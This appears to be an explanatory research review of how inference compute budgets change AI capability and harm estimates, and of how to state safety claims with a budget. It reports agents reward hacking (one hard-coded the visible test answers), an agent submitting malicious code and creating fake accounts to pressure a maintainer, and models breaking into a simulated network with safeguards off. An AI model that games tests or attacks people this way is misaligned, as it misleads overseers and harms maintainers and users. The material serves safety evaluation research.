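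Evaluators also choose the largest budget they test. AISI normally caps each task at 2.5 million tokens when it compares models over time, and its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* acknowledges that this understates what the models can do. Without the cap, the newest models would succeed so often that AISI couldn't estimate the length of task they can handle. The cap makes models comparable, but it doesn't match the budget of any particular attacker or company.

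### Newer models gain more from the same increase

A model's *time horizon* is the length of task it can complete with a given reliability (AISI uses 80 percent), measured by how long a human expert would need. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased one recent model's horizon on cybersecurity tasks from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. At the frontier, the same increase raised the horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. For models released over the previous year, AISI's estimated trend was about 60 percent steeper at the larger budget, so testing with a small budget also underestimates how quickly capability is growing.

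McFadyen and colleagues looked for the source of these gains by comparing models task by task. Newer models solved more tasks on all six benchmarks in this analysis, especially the difficult ones. They were also more consistent on the tasks they could solve, on every benchmark except HealthBench. They used fewer tokens per solved task on only four of the six. However, AISI reports that newer models did worse than their predecessors on 10 to 30 percent of tasks, depending on the benchmark.

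A fixed budget gives less protection with each generation of models. On The Last Ones, AISI gave seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 a budget of 10 million tokens each. GPT-4o, the oldest, completed an average of 1.7 steps, and Claude Opus 4.6, the newest, completed 9.8. Increasing the budget to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59 percent and required no special skill from the operator.

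### One long run or ten short ones

McFadyen and colleagues compared giving an agent one long run with splitting the same token budget among ten independent runs. With the split budget, they counted a task as solved if any run solved it, which is equivalent to best-of-10 sampling with a scorer that never makes a mistake.

| Benchmark | One long run | Any of ten shorter runs |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% |
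| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% |
| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% |

HealthBench gives partial credit, so success there means a score above the study's median. Performance on its medical questions plateaued with longer runs, but fresh starts helped a great deal. A company that drew ten answers and could recognize the best one would therefore see a large gain beyond the plateau.

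On all five benchmarks, newer models gained less from splitting the budget into shorter runs, although the trend rests on only six models. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did better with one long run than with ten shorter ones. If this continues, the best use of extra compute will increasingly be one long run, but the n-fold limit covers only sets of independent runs.

### A hardened network in December 2026

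The newest evidence comes from AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy is a simulated company network with strong security controls. AISI's earlier ranges contained a weak route for models to find, but Zero Energy has no deliberate way in. AISI spent five months building it and expected it to stay difficult for much longer than it did. The figures in the table come from Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

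| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

A fixed spending cap would have become less protective from one version to the next. A limit of $200 per attempt would have stopped more than half of GPT-6 Astra's successful runs but at most half of GPT-6.2 Astra's. GPT-5.6 Sol failed, but according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), AISI thinks it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

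Both Astra models formed hypotheses about the network, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before.

AISI switched off the models' cybersecurity safeguards for the test, and no human defenders were watching the network. A setup error also gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended. More importantly, the models attacked because the test required it. Their success shows their capability when asked, but not their *propensity*, which is their tendency to do anything similar when they have the choice.

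### Errors that differ from run to run

*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) tries to measure how failures change with longer reasoning by splitting errors into a consistent part, *bias*, and a random part, *variance*. Each model answered the same question at least 30 times. Bias is how far the model's average behavior is from the right answer, and variance is how much its runs differ from one another. A model that always picks the same wrong answer has only bias, while one that picks a different wrong answer each time has mostly variance.

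Their test of coding agents shows the arithmetic. They check each program against a set of unit tests, small automatic checks of whether code works, and measure the squared distance from passing them all. If a program passes a particular test in a fraction p of runs, the error for that test is

$$\underbrace{1-p}_{\text{error}} = \underbrace{(1-p)^2}_{\text{bias}^2} + \underbrace{p(1-p)}_{\text{variance}}.$$

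Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance *error-incoherence*. Over many tests, it is the total variance divided by the total error.

Across science questions, coding tasks and questions about AI safety, errors became more incoherent as models reasoned longer or took more actions. Harder questions take longer, but the pattern also held between runs of the same model on the same question. Runs longer than the median for that question had more incoherent errors than shorter ones, with similar accuracy. Setting a larger reasoning budget, by contrast, slightly reduced incoherence for every model except Claude Sonnet 4, perhaps because models with more room to reason correct more of their mistakes. The budget an operator sets and the length a model happens to use are therefore poor substitutes for each other.

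The paper's conclusions about future AI drew strong criticism. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM objects that "incoherence" suggests an agent too muddled to pursue a goal, while the measure only records the share of error due to variance. The formula above supports this objection. For a single test, the share equals the pass probability p, so a program that passes 99 percent of the time is 99 percent incoherent. A nearly flawless agent could thus be rated highly incoherent, and the rating would not show whether its remaining failures were dangerous.

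RobertM also disputes the claim that larger models are often more incoherent. In Google's Gemma 3 family, incoherence fell with model size on four of five groups of questions and rose slightly on the hardest. In reply, the paper's side agreed that the term "incoherence" was confusing and that some of the writing overstated what the results imply for alignment, especially for superintelligence. The current version of the paper uses the narrower term "error-incoherence".

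RobertM accepted the finding about length, but it may not reflect a change in the model. A short chain of plausible reasoning may be able to justify only one or two of a question's answers, while a long chain can justify several, so longer runs would disagree more because of the question itself. The experiments don't distinguish this explanation from the possibility that models become less consistent as they reason.

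Selecting among runs helps only when the runs vary, whatever causes the variation. Suppose two coding agents each solve half of a set of ten tasks on average. One always solves the same five tasks, and the other solves each task half the time. Choosing the best of ten runs with a reliable scorer does nothing for the first agent, but it raises the second agent's success rate from 50 to 99.9 percent.

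The same arithmetic applies to harm. The table compares two agents that each cause harm in 1 percent of uses. One causes harm in every run on 1 percent of tasks, and the other in a random 1 percent of runs on every task. The operator draws 100 independent runs and keeps one.

| How the operator chooses | Harm always on the same tasks | Harm at random |
|---|---|---|
| No selection, one run | 1% | 1% |
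| Scorer ranks harmful runs highest | 1% | 63% |
| Scorer is unrelated to harm | 1% | 1% |
| Scorer ranks harmful runs lowest | 1% | Practically zero |

Random failures look milder than systematic ones because running the agent again often avoids them, but they are much worse when a flawed scorer selects among many runs. If longer reasoning does make failures more random, it gives an outer search more varied runs to select from, which can help or hurt. When Hägele and colleagues instead averaged the answers of up to 32 runs of OpenAI's o4-mini, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of runs and bias stayed the same. Averaging works for multiple-choice questions, but an agent usually can't average its actions or take them back.

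The study provides little evidence about flawed scorers. Hägele and colleagues had to use tasks with a known right answer, and they believe the training goals for these tasks matched what people wanted. Where training rewards the wrong thing, they expect systematic error to dominate as models improve. They tested models from the summer of 2025, including o3-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, which are far less capable than the models that broke into Zero Energy.

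### Misconduct at different budgets

Coding agents offer the closest test of whether a longer search makes agents exploit their scorers. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, gave agents 30 programming tasks, from a small file parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests that checked each required feature separately. Hidden tests checked whether the features worked together, as the written instructions required. Zhao and colleagues call the difference between the two pass rates the reward hacking gap.

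Every model tested could pass nearly all the visible tests, but many of the programs failed the hidden ones. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that just stored the answers to the visible tests. The gap between visible and hidden pass rates grew with the size of the task. Its 90th percentile, the cutoff for the worst tenth of runs, rose by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the length of the reference solution.

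To vary the amount of search, Zhao and colleagues ran the agents in outer loops that prompted them for repeated revisions. More steps did not close the gap. For Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents made by Anthropic and OpenAI, the typical gap started small and grew later in the search, and the worst gaps often widened too. The effect of the search method depended on the agent. With Codex, a loop that always kept the program with the best visible score produced the largest gap, as expected from over-optimization. With OpenCode, an open-source agent, the same loop did better on the hidden tests than a more elaborate tree search.

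A widening gap between visible and hidden test scores doesn't prove that true quality fell. An empty program fails both sets of tests and has a gap of zero. If an agent goes from passing 20 percent of visible tests and 10 percent of hidden ones to passing 100 and 60 percent, its gap grows from 10 points to 40 even though its program passes six times as many hidden tests. The gap also reflects lack of skill as well as dishonesty. Weaker models had larger gaps, although they are presumably no more inclined to cheat. The experiment does show that extra search left the visible score a poor guide to real quality.

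Other researchers vary *reasoning effort*, a setting that controls how much a model reasons before it acts. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (Gloaguen, Mündler et al., 2026) tests coding agents on 200 reports of bugs that had already been fixed. The agents should have left the code alone, but they made unnecessary changes in 35 to 65 percent of cases. Raising GPT-5.4 mini's reasoning effort hardly helped.

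| Reasoning effort | Cases where GPT-5.4 mini correctly left the code alone |
|---|---|
| Low | 61.5% |
| Medium | 63.3% |
| High | 64.3% |
| Extra high | 65.8% |

Gloaguen and colleagues found no significant effect of effort, but their rank test could not have detected one at the usual threshold of 0.05. With four effort levels, even a perfect upward trend gives a p-value of 0.083. The trend is still small compared with ordinary variation. In the main experiment, the same model at its highest setting left the code alone in 60.5 percent of cases, which is further from 65.8 percent than the low setting's rate was.

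Instructions mattered far more than compute. When the prompt told GPT-5.4 mini to check whether the bug still existed and to change nothing if it didn't, the correct rate rose from 60.5 to 88.5 percent. The model also left more half-fixed bugs alone, however, so the prompt did not simply improve its judgment. Unnecessary edits are a minor form of misbehavior, but the experiment shows that a bad tendency can persist at every budget.

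Higher effort can also change what an agent tries to do. In *AI4AI-Bench* (2026), agents had four hours to improve the way an AI system learns. From the lowest effort setting to the highest, the share of submissions that changed the learning algorithm itself rose from 8 to 64 percent. With Codex, the median number of edited lines rose from 18 to 246, and the median cost per task rose from $1.69 to $34.60. The task called for bold changes, so this isn't misconduct. But a company that reviewed an agent only at low effort would rarely see the kind of change the agent makes most of the time at high effort.

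*What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) compares effort settings across eight models and finds that models usually solve more tasks at higher effort but fail some that they solved at lower effort. In one comparison, a net gain of 16 tasks hid such losses. As with best-of-n sampling, a test at the highest setting doesn't cover the lower ones.

Extra effort sometimes made models worse teammates. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) compared six models at their default and high settings on the same tasks. In 66 comparisons, a model gave in only at high effort, and in 37 it gave in only at the default setting, a difference that chance would rarely produce. But high effort significantly improved four of the qualities that the benchmark measures. On tasks about taking initiative, Kimi K3.1 Pro passed 52 percent of its test runs at the default setting and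 27 percent at high effort, where it wrote more text but used its tools less.

None of these studies counts serious harm, such as an attack on a real person's computer, and a small search budget doesn't rule it out. In July 2026, during one of AISI's tests, an AI agent submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to put pressure on its maintainer. It did this in an ordinary run, with no outer search that drew many attempts and kept the highest-scoring one. The n-fold limit would have capped misconduct at this agent's own rate, which was already too high.

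Testing whether misconduct rises with the budget takes many more runs than testing capability. Twelve successes in twelve runs are enough to show that GPT-6.2 Astra can break into a network like Zero Energy, but if none of those runs involved misconduct, evaluators could conclude with 95 percent confidence only that the misconduct rate is below about 22 percent. To show that it is below 1 in 1,000, they need about 3,000 runs without misconduct at each budget. A typical successful run on Zero Energy cost $168, so 3,000 runs would cost about $500,000.

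## Writing safety claims that name a compute budget

Thousands of runs without harm at one compute budget support a safety claim only for that budget. To argue that a system is safe, a developer can either look for a design whose safety doesn't depend on the budget or state the budget in the claim. Stating the budget also requires a measured rate of harm and someone to keep the system within that budget.

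### Designs that should not depend on weakness

In *Robustness to Scale*, Garrabrant (2018) asked that an AI alignment proposal keep working, or at least fail gracefully, when the AI's capabilities change. A proposal is robust to scaling up if it doesn't rely on the AI being weak, and robust to scaling down if it doesn't rely on the AI being nearly perfect. It is robust to relative scale if it doesn't need the parts of a system to be equally strong, for instance when one part suggests plans and another looks for faults in them.

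Scott Garrabrant's check for scaling up is to imagine that the AI actually maximizes whatever it optimizes for. Best-of-n sampling with a flawed scorer fails this check because the output with the highest possible proxy score may be an exploit. A quantilizer with q fixed at 0.1 passes with respect to sampling, since extra samples locate the top tenth more accurately without making any output more than ten times likelier than it was under the base distribution. Relative scale also matters for search. If a company upgrades the model that drafts plans but keeps the old scorer, the new drafts may contain tricks that the scorer can't catch.

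Garrabrant is very worried about proposals that lack robustness to scale, because he thinks AI is early on its growth curve and expects large jumps in capability to come quickly. He doesn't make robustness an absolute requirement, though, since it is very difficult to achieve. He writes that people may have to depend on systems without it and take care not to push them too far, and he asks only that they realize they are doing so.

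Commenters under the post mostly adopted his terms but disagreed about how much each one mattered. One, adamShimi, doubted that relative scale is as fundamental as the other two, because parts that developers train in the same way will usually be about equally strong. Another was less concerned about scaling down, since developers can often check that a component is well above the level at which the system would fail. A commenter with a background in complex systems warned that properties that look independent of scale usually hold over only some orders of magnitude. Another feared that the standard would lead people to scrap useful ideas, and suggested publishing them with their failure modes.

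Those last two comments come close to the opposing position, that a safety claim means little until it names the range of budgets it covers. According to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026), AISI wants people to read every estimate of a new model's cyber risk together with the compute budget used to produce it. McFadyen and colleagues add that both ends of a capability curve matter, because the high-budget end indicates what a rich attacker could do and the low-budget end what almost anyone could.

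### The precedent in cryptography

Cryptographers have long written claims that name a compute budget. In *concrete security*, a claim about a cipher has the form "no attacker who computes for at most time t succeeds with probability above ε." The simplest attack is to guess keys. A 56-bit key has 2^56 possible values, about 72 quadrillion, so an attacker who tries t of them finds the right one with probability t/2^56. The risk grows in proportion to the attacker's budget, as it does under the n-fold limit.

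In 1977 the US government adopted the Data Encryption Standard, a cipher with 56-bit keys. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a key in 56 hours. The number of possible keys had not changed, but testing each one had become much cheaper.

The comparison is imperfect in two ways that affect how to write a claim about AI. First, a cipher's designers can double an attacker's work by adding one bit to the key, which creates almost no extra work for users, so they can build in enormous margins. Nobody can halve a language model's rate of harm that easily. Second, a concrete security claim covers every method an attacker might use within time t, though it is usually a well-tested conjecture, not a theorem. The n-fold limit is a theorem, but it covers only systems that choose among n complete draws from a fixed base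 policy, so a claim that relies on it has to specify the search procedure as well as the budget.

### A claim with its budget

For the assistant that plans database migrations, a complete claim might have these parts.

| Part of the claim | Example |
|---|---|
| Search procedure | A named version of the model drafts complete plans from a fixed prompt, and a scorer picks one |
| Search budget | At most 100 drafts per task |
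| Base-policy harm rate | Below 1 in a million drafts, with 95% confidence |
| Resulting bound | Below 1 harmful plan in 10,000 tasks, whatever the scorer prefers |
| Enforcement | The operator's software counts drafts, and an outside auditor checks its logs |

The harm rate comes from counting. If each draft is harmful with probability p, then m independent drafts contain no harmful one with probability $(1-p)^m$. Testers who see none can rule out, with 95 percent confidence, any p for which that probability is below 0.05, which leaves

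$$p \;\le\; 1 - 0.05^{1/m} \;\approx\; \frac{3}{m}.$$

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*, because the natural logarithm of 20 is nearly 3. Let h be the highest acceptable chance of harm per task. With a budget of n, the base rate must be below h/n, so the testers need about 3n/h clean drafts. The table uses h = 1 in 10,000 and assumes a person takes one minute to inspect a draft.

| Search budget (n) | Base rate must be below | Clean drafts needed | Inspection time |
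|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 3 working months |
| 100 | 1 in a million | 3 million | 24 working years |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 million | 300 million | 2,400 working years |

Generating the drafts is easier than inspecting them. A deployed system already draws n drafts for every task, so the test uses as much generation compute as 3/h tasks, or 30,000 here, whatever the budget. A company that serves millions of tasks could run this test. At large budgets, inspecting every draft by hand is impractical, so testers would have to use an automated judge, and the claim would then depend on the judge's accuracy. If the judge misses half of all harmful drafts at random, testers can compensate by generating twice as many drafts, but if it misses every harmful draft of a certain kind, no number of drafts will reveal that kind.

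A single failure also lengthens the test. *CORE-RL* (2026), which tests control policies, uses the same formula to certify a failure rate below 5 percent with 90 percent confidence. This takes 45 episodes with no failures, 77 with one and 105 with two. For the migration assistant, one harmful draft would raise the requirement at n = 100 from 3 million to about 4.7 million, and two would raise it to 6.3 million.

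The choice of 95 percent is only a convention. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) instead bases the required evidence on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Let L be how many times worse it is to deploy an unsafe model than to delay a safe one, and let O be the odds, before testing, that the model is unsafe. The test results must then be at most 1/(L·O) times as likely under an unsafe model as under a safe one. If the test has to distinguish a harm rate from one half as large, a regulator with L = 100 and even odds would need about 9,200 clean draws for a harm rate of 1 in 1,000, 92,000 for 1 in 10,000, and 9.2 million for 1 in a million. These counts are about three times what the rule of three gives.

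Testers who watch the results as they arrive can also fool themselves, for example by continuing after a failure until the estimate looks good. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) offers a stopping rule that avoids this. It keeps an upper limit on the chance that the next input will cause a kind of failure the testers haven't seen. The limit remains valid however often they check it, so they can stop when it falls below their threshold. It has to depend on the data, because there could always be many kinds of failure too rare to have appeared yet, and a limit chosen beforehand would have to be 100 percent. The n-fold limit applies to the combined chance of all the unseen failures. If that chance is below 1 in a million per draft, choosing among 100 drafts keeps it below 1 in 10,000.

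All these figures are averages over tasks. If half the drafts for one task in a million are harmful, and no others are, the average rate is 1 in 2 million and the system meets the claim. But a user with that task has a 50% chance of getting a harmful draft even if the system generates only one.

### Forecasting the worst cases from a small test

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate the danger of such rare prompts from a much smaller test. For each test prompt, they measure the chance p that a single answer shows harmful behavior. This chance can be 1 in 100,000 for a prompt that has never produced a harmful answer, and how these small chances vary between prompts helps estimate the danger of the prompts that the test missed.

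They convert each chance to a score and assume that the share of prompts above a given score, S(ψ), has a logarithm that falls in a straight line at the high end:

$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln p), \qquad \ln S(\psi) \approx a\,\psi + b.$$

The *Gumbel-tail method* fits a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. Setting S equal to 1/N gives the score that one prompt in N exceeds, which is −(ln N + b)/a. The method is named after the Gumbel distribution, which often describes the largest values in a big sample.

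For example, suppose one prompt in 100 has a p of at least 1 in a million (10⁻⁶), and one in 1,000 has a p of at least 1 in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). The exponent then shrinks by a factor of 1.5 when the number of prompts grows tenfold. If that continues, the next two exponents are −2.67 and −1.78. The last column below gives the chance that a batch of 100 drafts contains a harmful one, which is also the risk of best-of-100 sampling if the scorer always prefers harmful drafts.

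| Share of prompts at least this risky | Chance of harm per draft | Chance of harm among 100 drafts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (measured) | 0.0001% | 0.01% |
| 1 in 1,000 (measured) | 0.01% | 1% |
| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | 0.2% | 19% |
| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | 1.7% | 81% |

Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts mainly on requests for instructions on making dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 test prompts to predict what would happen with 10,000 or more. They compared their method with a simpler one that fits a bell curve to all the scores. The table gives the average error in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was off by a factor of ten.

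| Forecast | Gumbel-tail method | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of harm on the single worst prompt | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts above a risk threshold | 0.8 | 3.3–4.0 |
| Chance of any harmful answer in deployment | 1.3 | 2.5 |

Forecasts of the worst prompt were within a factor of ten 72 percent of the time, and 86 percent of the time for forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000. The Gumbel-tail method underestimated, which is the dangerous kind of error, 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for the bell curve.

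An average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 20. Since the bound multiplies the budget by the harm rate, underestimating the rate twentyfold makes the bound too low by the same factor as letting the budget grow from 100 drafts to 2,000. A forecast this rough can show that a claim is false by a wide margin, or that a large test is worth running. It can't replace the 3 million drafts when a claim has no margin for error.

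The forecast also assumes that the line stays straight far beyond the test data, and that the test prompts include the kinds that cause the worst failures in deployment. Jones and colleagues drew their test and deployment prompts from the same source and extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude. They didn't study attackers who adjust their prompts to the model.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, found that the second assumption easily fails. If a dangerous kind of prompt is too rare to appear in the test but common enough to appear in deployment, the line is fitted only to the other prompts and the forecast is too low. They tested eleven open models, with 270 million to 32 billion parameters, on real user prompts labeled toxic in a dataset, and scored each prompt by the probability that the answer would begin with an offensive word. The worst-case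 forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one example, chosen because its error was large, the forecast from 250 test prompts was 1.8 orders of magnitude below what they observed on another 2,050 prompts.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model until the forecast is accurate. During training, they repeatedly split a set of prompts into a small test and a large mock deployment, and penalize the model for any gap between the forecast and the outcome. In a game where a small model had to keep a password secret, this training cut the squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60. A gentler version that barely changed the model cut the error on the toxic prompts by a factor of only about 3. They warn that a model may learn to lower its risk scores without becoming safer, so they recommend checking it with measurements not used in training.

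### Many drafts from one prompt

Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, point out that the forecasts of Jones and colleagues describe how risk varies across prompts, and that this pattern may reflect the collection of prompts more than the model. Best-of-n sampling draws many answers to one prompt, so a claim about it also needs the rate of harm for individual prompts.

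Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimate that rate by sampling from a deliberately unsafe version of the model. They make the unsafe version by adding a vector to the model's internal activations that pushes it toward harmful answers. Let D be the original model, U the unsafe one, and h(x) equal 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. Then

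$$P_D(\text{harm}) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim U}\!\left[\frac{D(x)}{U(x)}\,h(x)\right].$$

If the unsafe model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to produce a particular harmful answer, each appearance of that answer counts as a thousandth of a failure. This technique, *importance sampling*, needed 10 to 20 times fewer draws than ordinary sampling to produce matching estimates, and could estimate rates of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 draws.

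Pernice and Aranguri instead blend the two models. They measure how often different blends comply with a harmful request, fit a trend to the blends that comply less than half the time, and extend it to the original model. They tested this on a small open model, Qwen 3 4B, and a copy that developers had altered so that it no longer refuses requests. Among prompts where the original model had never complied in 100 tries, the method had to identify those where it would comply at least once in 100,000. The method did this as well as ordinary sampling, with up to 30 times fewer draws.

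A safety claim for a budget of 10,000 needs 300 million drafts, which a thirtyfold saving would cut to 10 million. But these studies could check their estimates against only 10,000 or 100,000 ordinary draws per prompt, too few to confirm the rate below 1 in 100 million that the claim needs. Both methods also need a less safe version of the model that fails in the same ways as the original. If it doesn't, importance sampling can easily miss failures that only the original shows.

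### How a valid claim stops being true

The bound for the migration assistant can fail even if the testers made no mistakes, because people can add search that the claim doesn't cover. Suppose the operator's software keeps to 100 drafts per task, but a user submits the same task 50 times and keeps the plan they like best. The user has then selected from 5,000 drafts, so the bound rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 200. If the user builds a plan one step at a time and selects at every step, the bound multiplies with each step.

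Angell and colleagues tested the effect of repeated requests by sending 313 harmful requests to five small open models, without any tricks to get around the safety training. They compared one answer per request, produced by always taking the most likely next token, with 10,000 random samples.

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one try | Requests with at least one in 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
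| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The safety ranking of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B reversed as the number of samples grew, so comparisons between models need to state a budget, just as claims about a single model do. Rewording a request, even without intending to trick the model, could also change the chance of harm by several orders of magnitude. An operator can limit how many requests each account makes, but a determined user can open more accounts.

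When a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can enforce a cap on compute. Users can draw as many samples as they can pay for, change the search procedure, or retrain the model. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, argues that if progress comes mainly from heavier use of compute at deployment, open weights become somewhat less useful and somewhat less risky, because users must pay for that compute. He makes an exception for people who need strong performance on only a few tasks, such as getting information about biological weapons. They can spend heavily on each task, so more models become dangerous in their hands. The abstract of an earlier version, Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), stated without the qualifier "somewhat" that rapid scaling would lower the importance of open-weight models.

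Any safety claim that relies on what people can afford weakens as prices fall. At one cent per draft, $100 buys 10,000 drafts, and the bound for the migration model is 1 percent. If the price falls to a tenth of a cent, the same $100 buys 100,000 drafts and the bound is 10 percent. Costs can fall fast, as they did between the two models that broke into AISI's Zero Energy network. A cap on the number of drafts avoids this problem if somebody enforces it. Cheaper compute also lowers the cost of generating drafts for a new test, but not the cost of having people inspect them.

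Distillation can make the claim false even if the operator stays within the cap. If developers train the assistant to reproduce its own best-of-100 choices, the rate of harm per draft can rise from 1 in a million to 1 in 10,000. Best-of-100 sampling from the new model can then return a harmful plan in 1 percent of tasks, a hundred times the certified limit. The claim therefore has to specify a model version and expire when the weights change.

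Ord describes an extreme case. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's predecessor to AlphaZero, alternated between search and distillation for 40 days. The final program had an estimated rating of 5,185 with search, while the best human players were in the low 3,000s. Without search it still reached 3,055, about the level of a professional. A safety claim about the original network without search would have given no information about the final network without search, even though the search budget is the same.

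### Inference budgets in rules and company reports

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, has the most detailed public rules on this point. The Code is voluntary and gives developers of the most advanced models a way to comply with their duties under the EU AI Act. Independent experts appointed by the Commission led the drafting.

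It treats inference compute as part of the risk in several places. A recital asks developers to consider the computing resources available when a model runs. Developers may use inference compute as a trigger for extra, lighter tests during a model's life. They must also tell the EU's AI Office which foreseeable conditions would invalidate their case for the model's safety, and update their report if one occurs. One example it gives of a reason to update is an increase in inference compute that materially changes what a model can do.

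For testing, the Code suggests adapting test-time compute so that evaluators don't underestimate a model. At a minimum, their effort must match the abilities of likely misusers and the way the model will be used. The Code also asks for compute budgets large enough for long and repeated runs. These provisions don't set a number, but a developer could state its search cap as a condition of its safety case, so that exceeding the cap would require an update.

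Companies' reports use budgets in ways that are hard to compare. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared eight developers' practices with the Code's rules on testing. The practices it recorded include flexible token limits in cybersecurity tests and "pass@5" results, which count a question as solved if any of five attempts succeeds.

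*Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) looked at one zero or near-zero result from each of several developers. OpenAI's came from repeated attempts at a single task. Anthropic's was a count of tasks, with 30 attempts at each. In a report on Google's Gemini, the model got 5 to 30 attempts, depending on the difficulty of the challenge. The audit used the earliest suitable document from each company, so it doesn't measure how common these practices are.

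How much a 0% success rate shows depends on the number of attempts. If a model fails 30 times in a row, we can say with 95 percent confidence only that its success rate is no higher than 9.5 percent per attempt. A model with a true rate of 1 percent has a 74 percent chance of failing all 30 attempts and a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 100. A reader who sees "0%" without the number of attempts can't tell whether the result covers an attacker with ten tries, let alone one with a thousand.

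Ord is mainly concerned about laws that use training compute to decide which models to regulate. The EU AI Act presumes systemic risk above 10^25 operations, and California's SB 53 uses a threshold of 10^26. He estimates that a model trained with 10^24 operations might perform like one trained with 10^27 if it used 10,000 times as much compute on each task. He doesn't argue for dropping the thresholds, because existing methods of scaling inference tend to plateau and models with more training also gain from inference. He suggests a lower threshold for models trained to use heavy inference, or a capability test that assumes a large inference budget. Governments would find it difficult to cap inference itself, since the work can be spread over many smaller data centers.

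Elsewhere, the Code already specifies an attacker's budget by requiring developers to protect their models from theft by groups comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. If the same group spent €1 million on a model's outputs instead, it could buy about 100 million drafts at one cent each. A model that does harm once in a million drafts would then produce about 100 harmful ones. A cap of 100 drafts per task would not protect against this unless the operator could recognize that the group's requests belong together.
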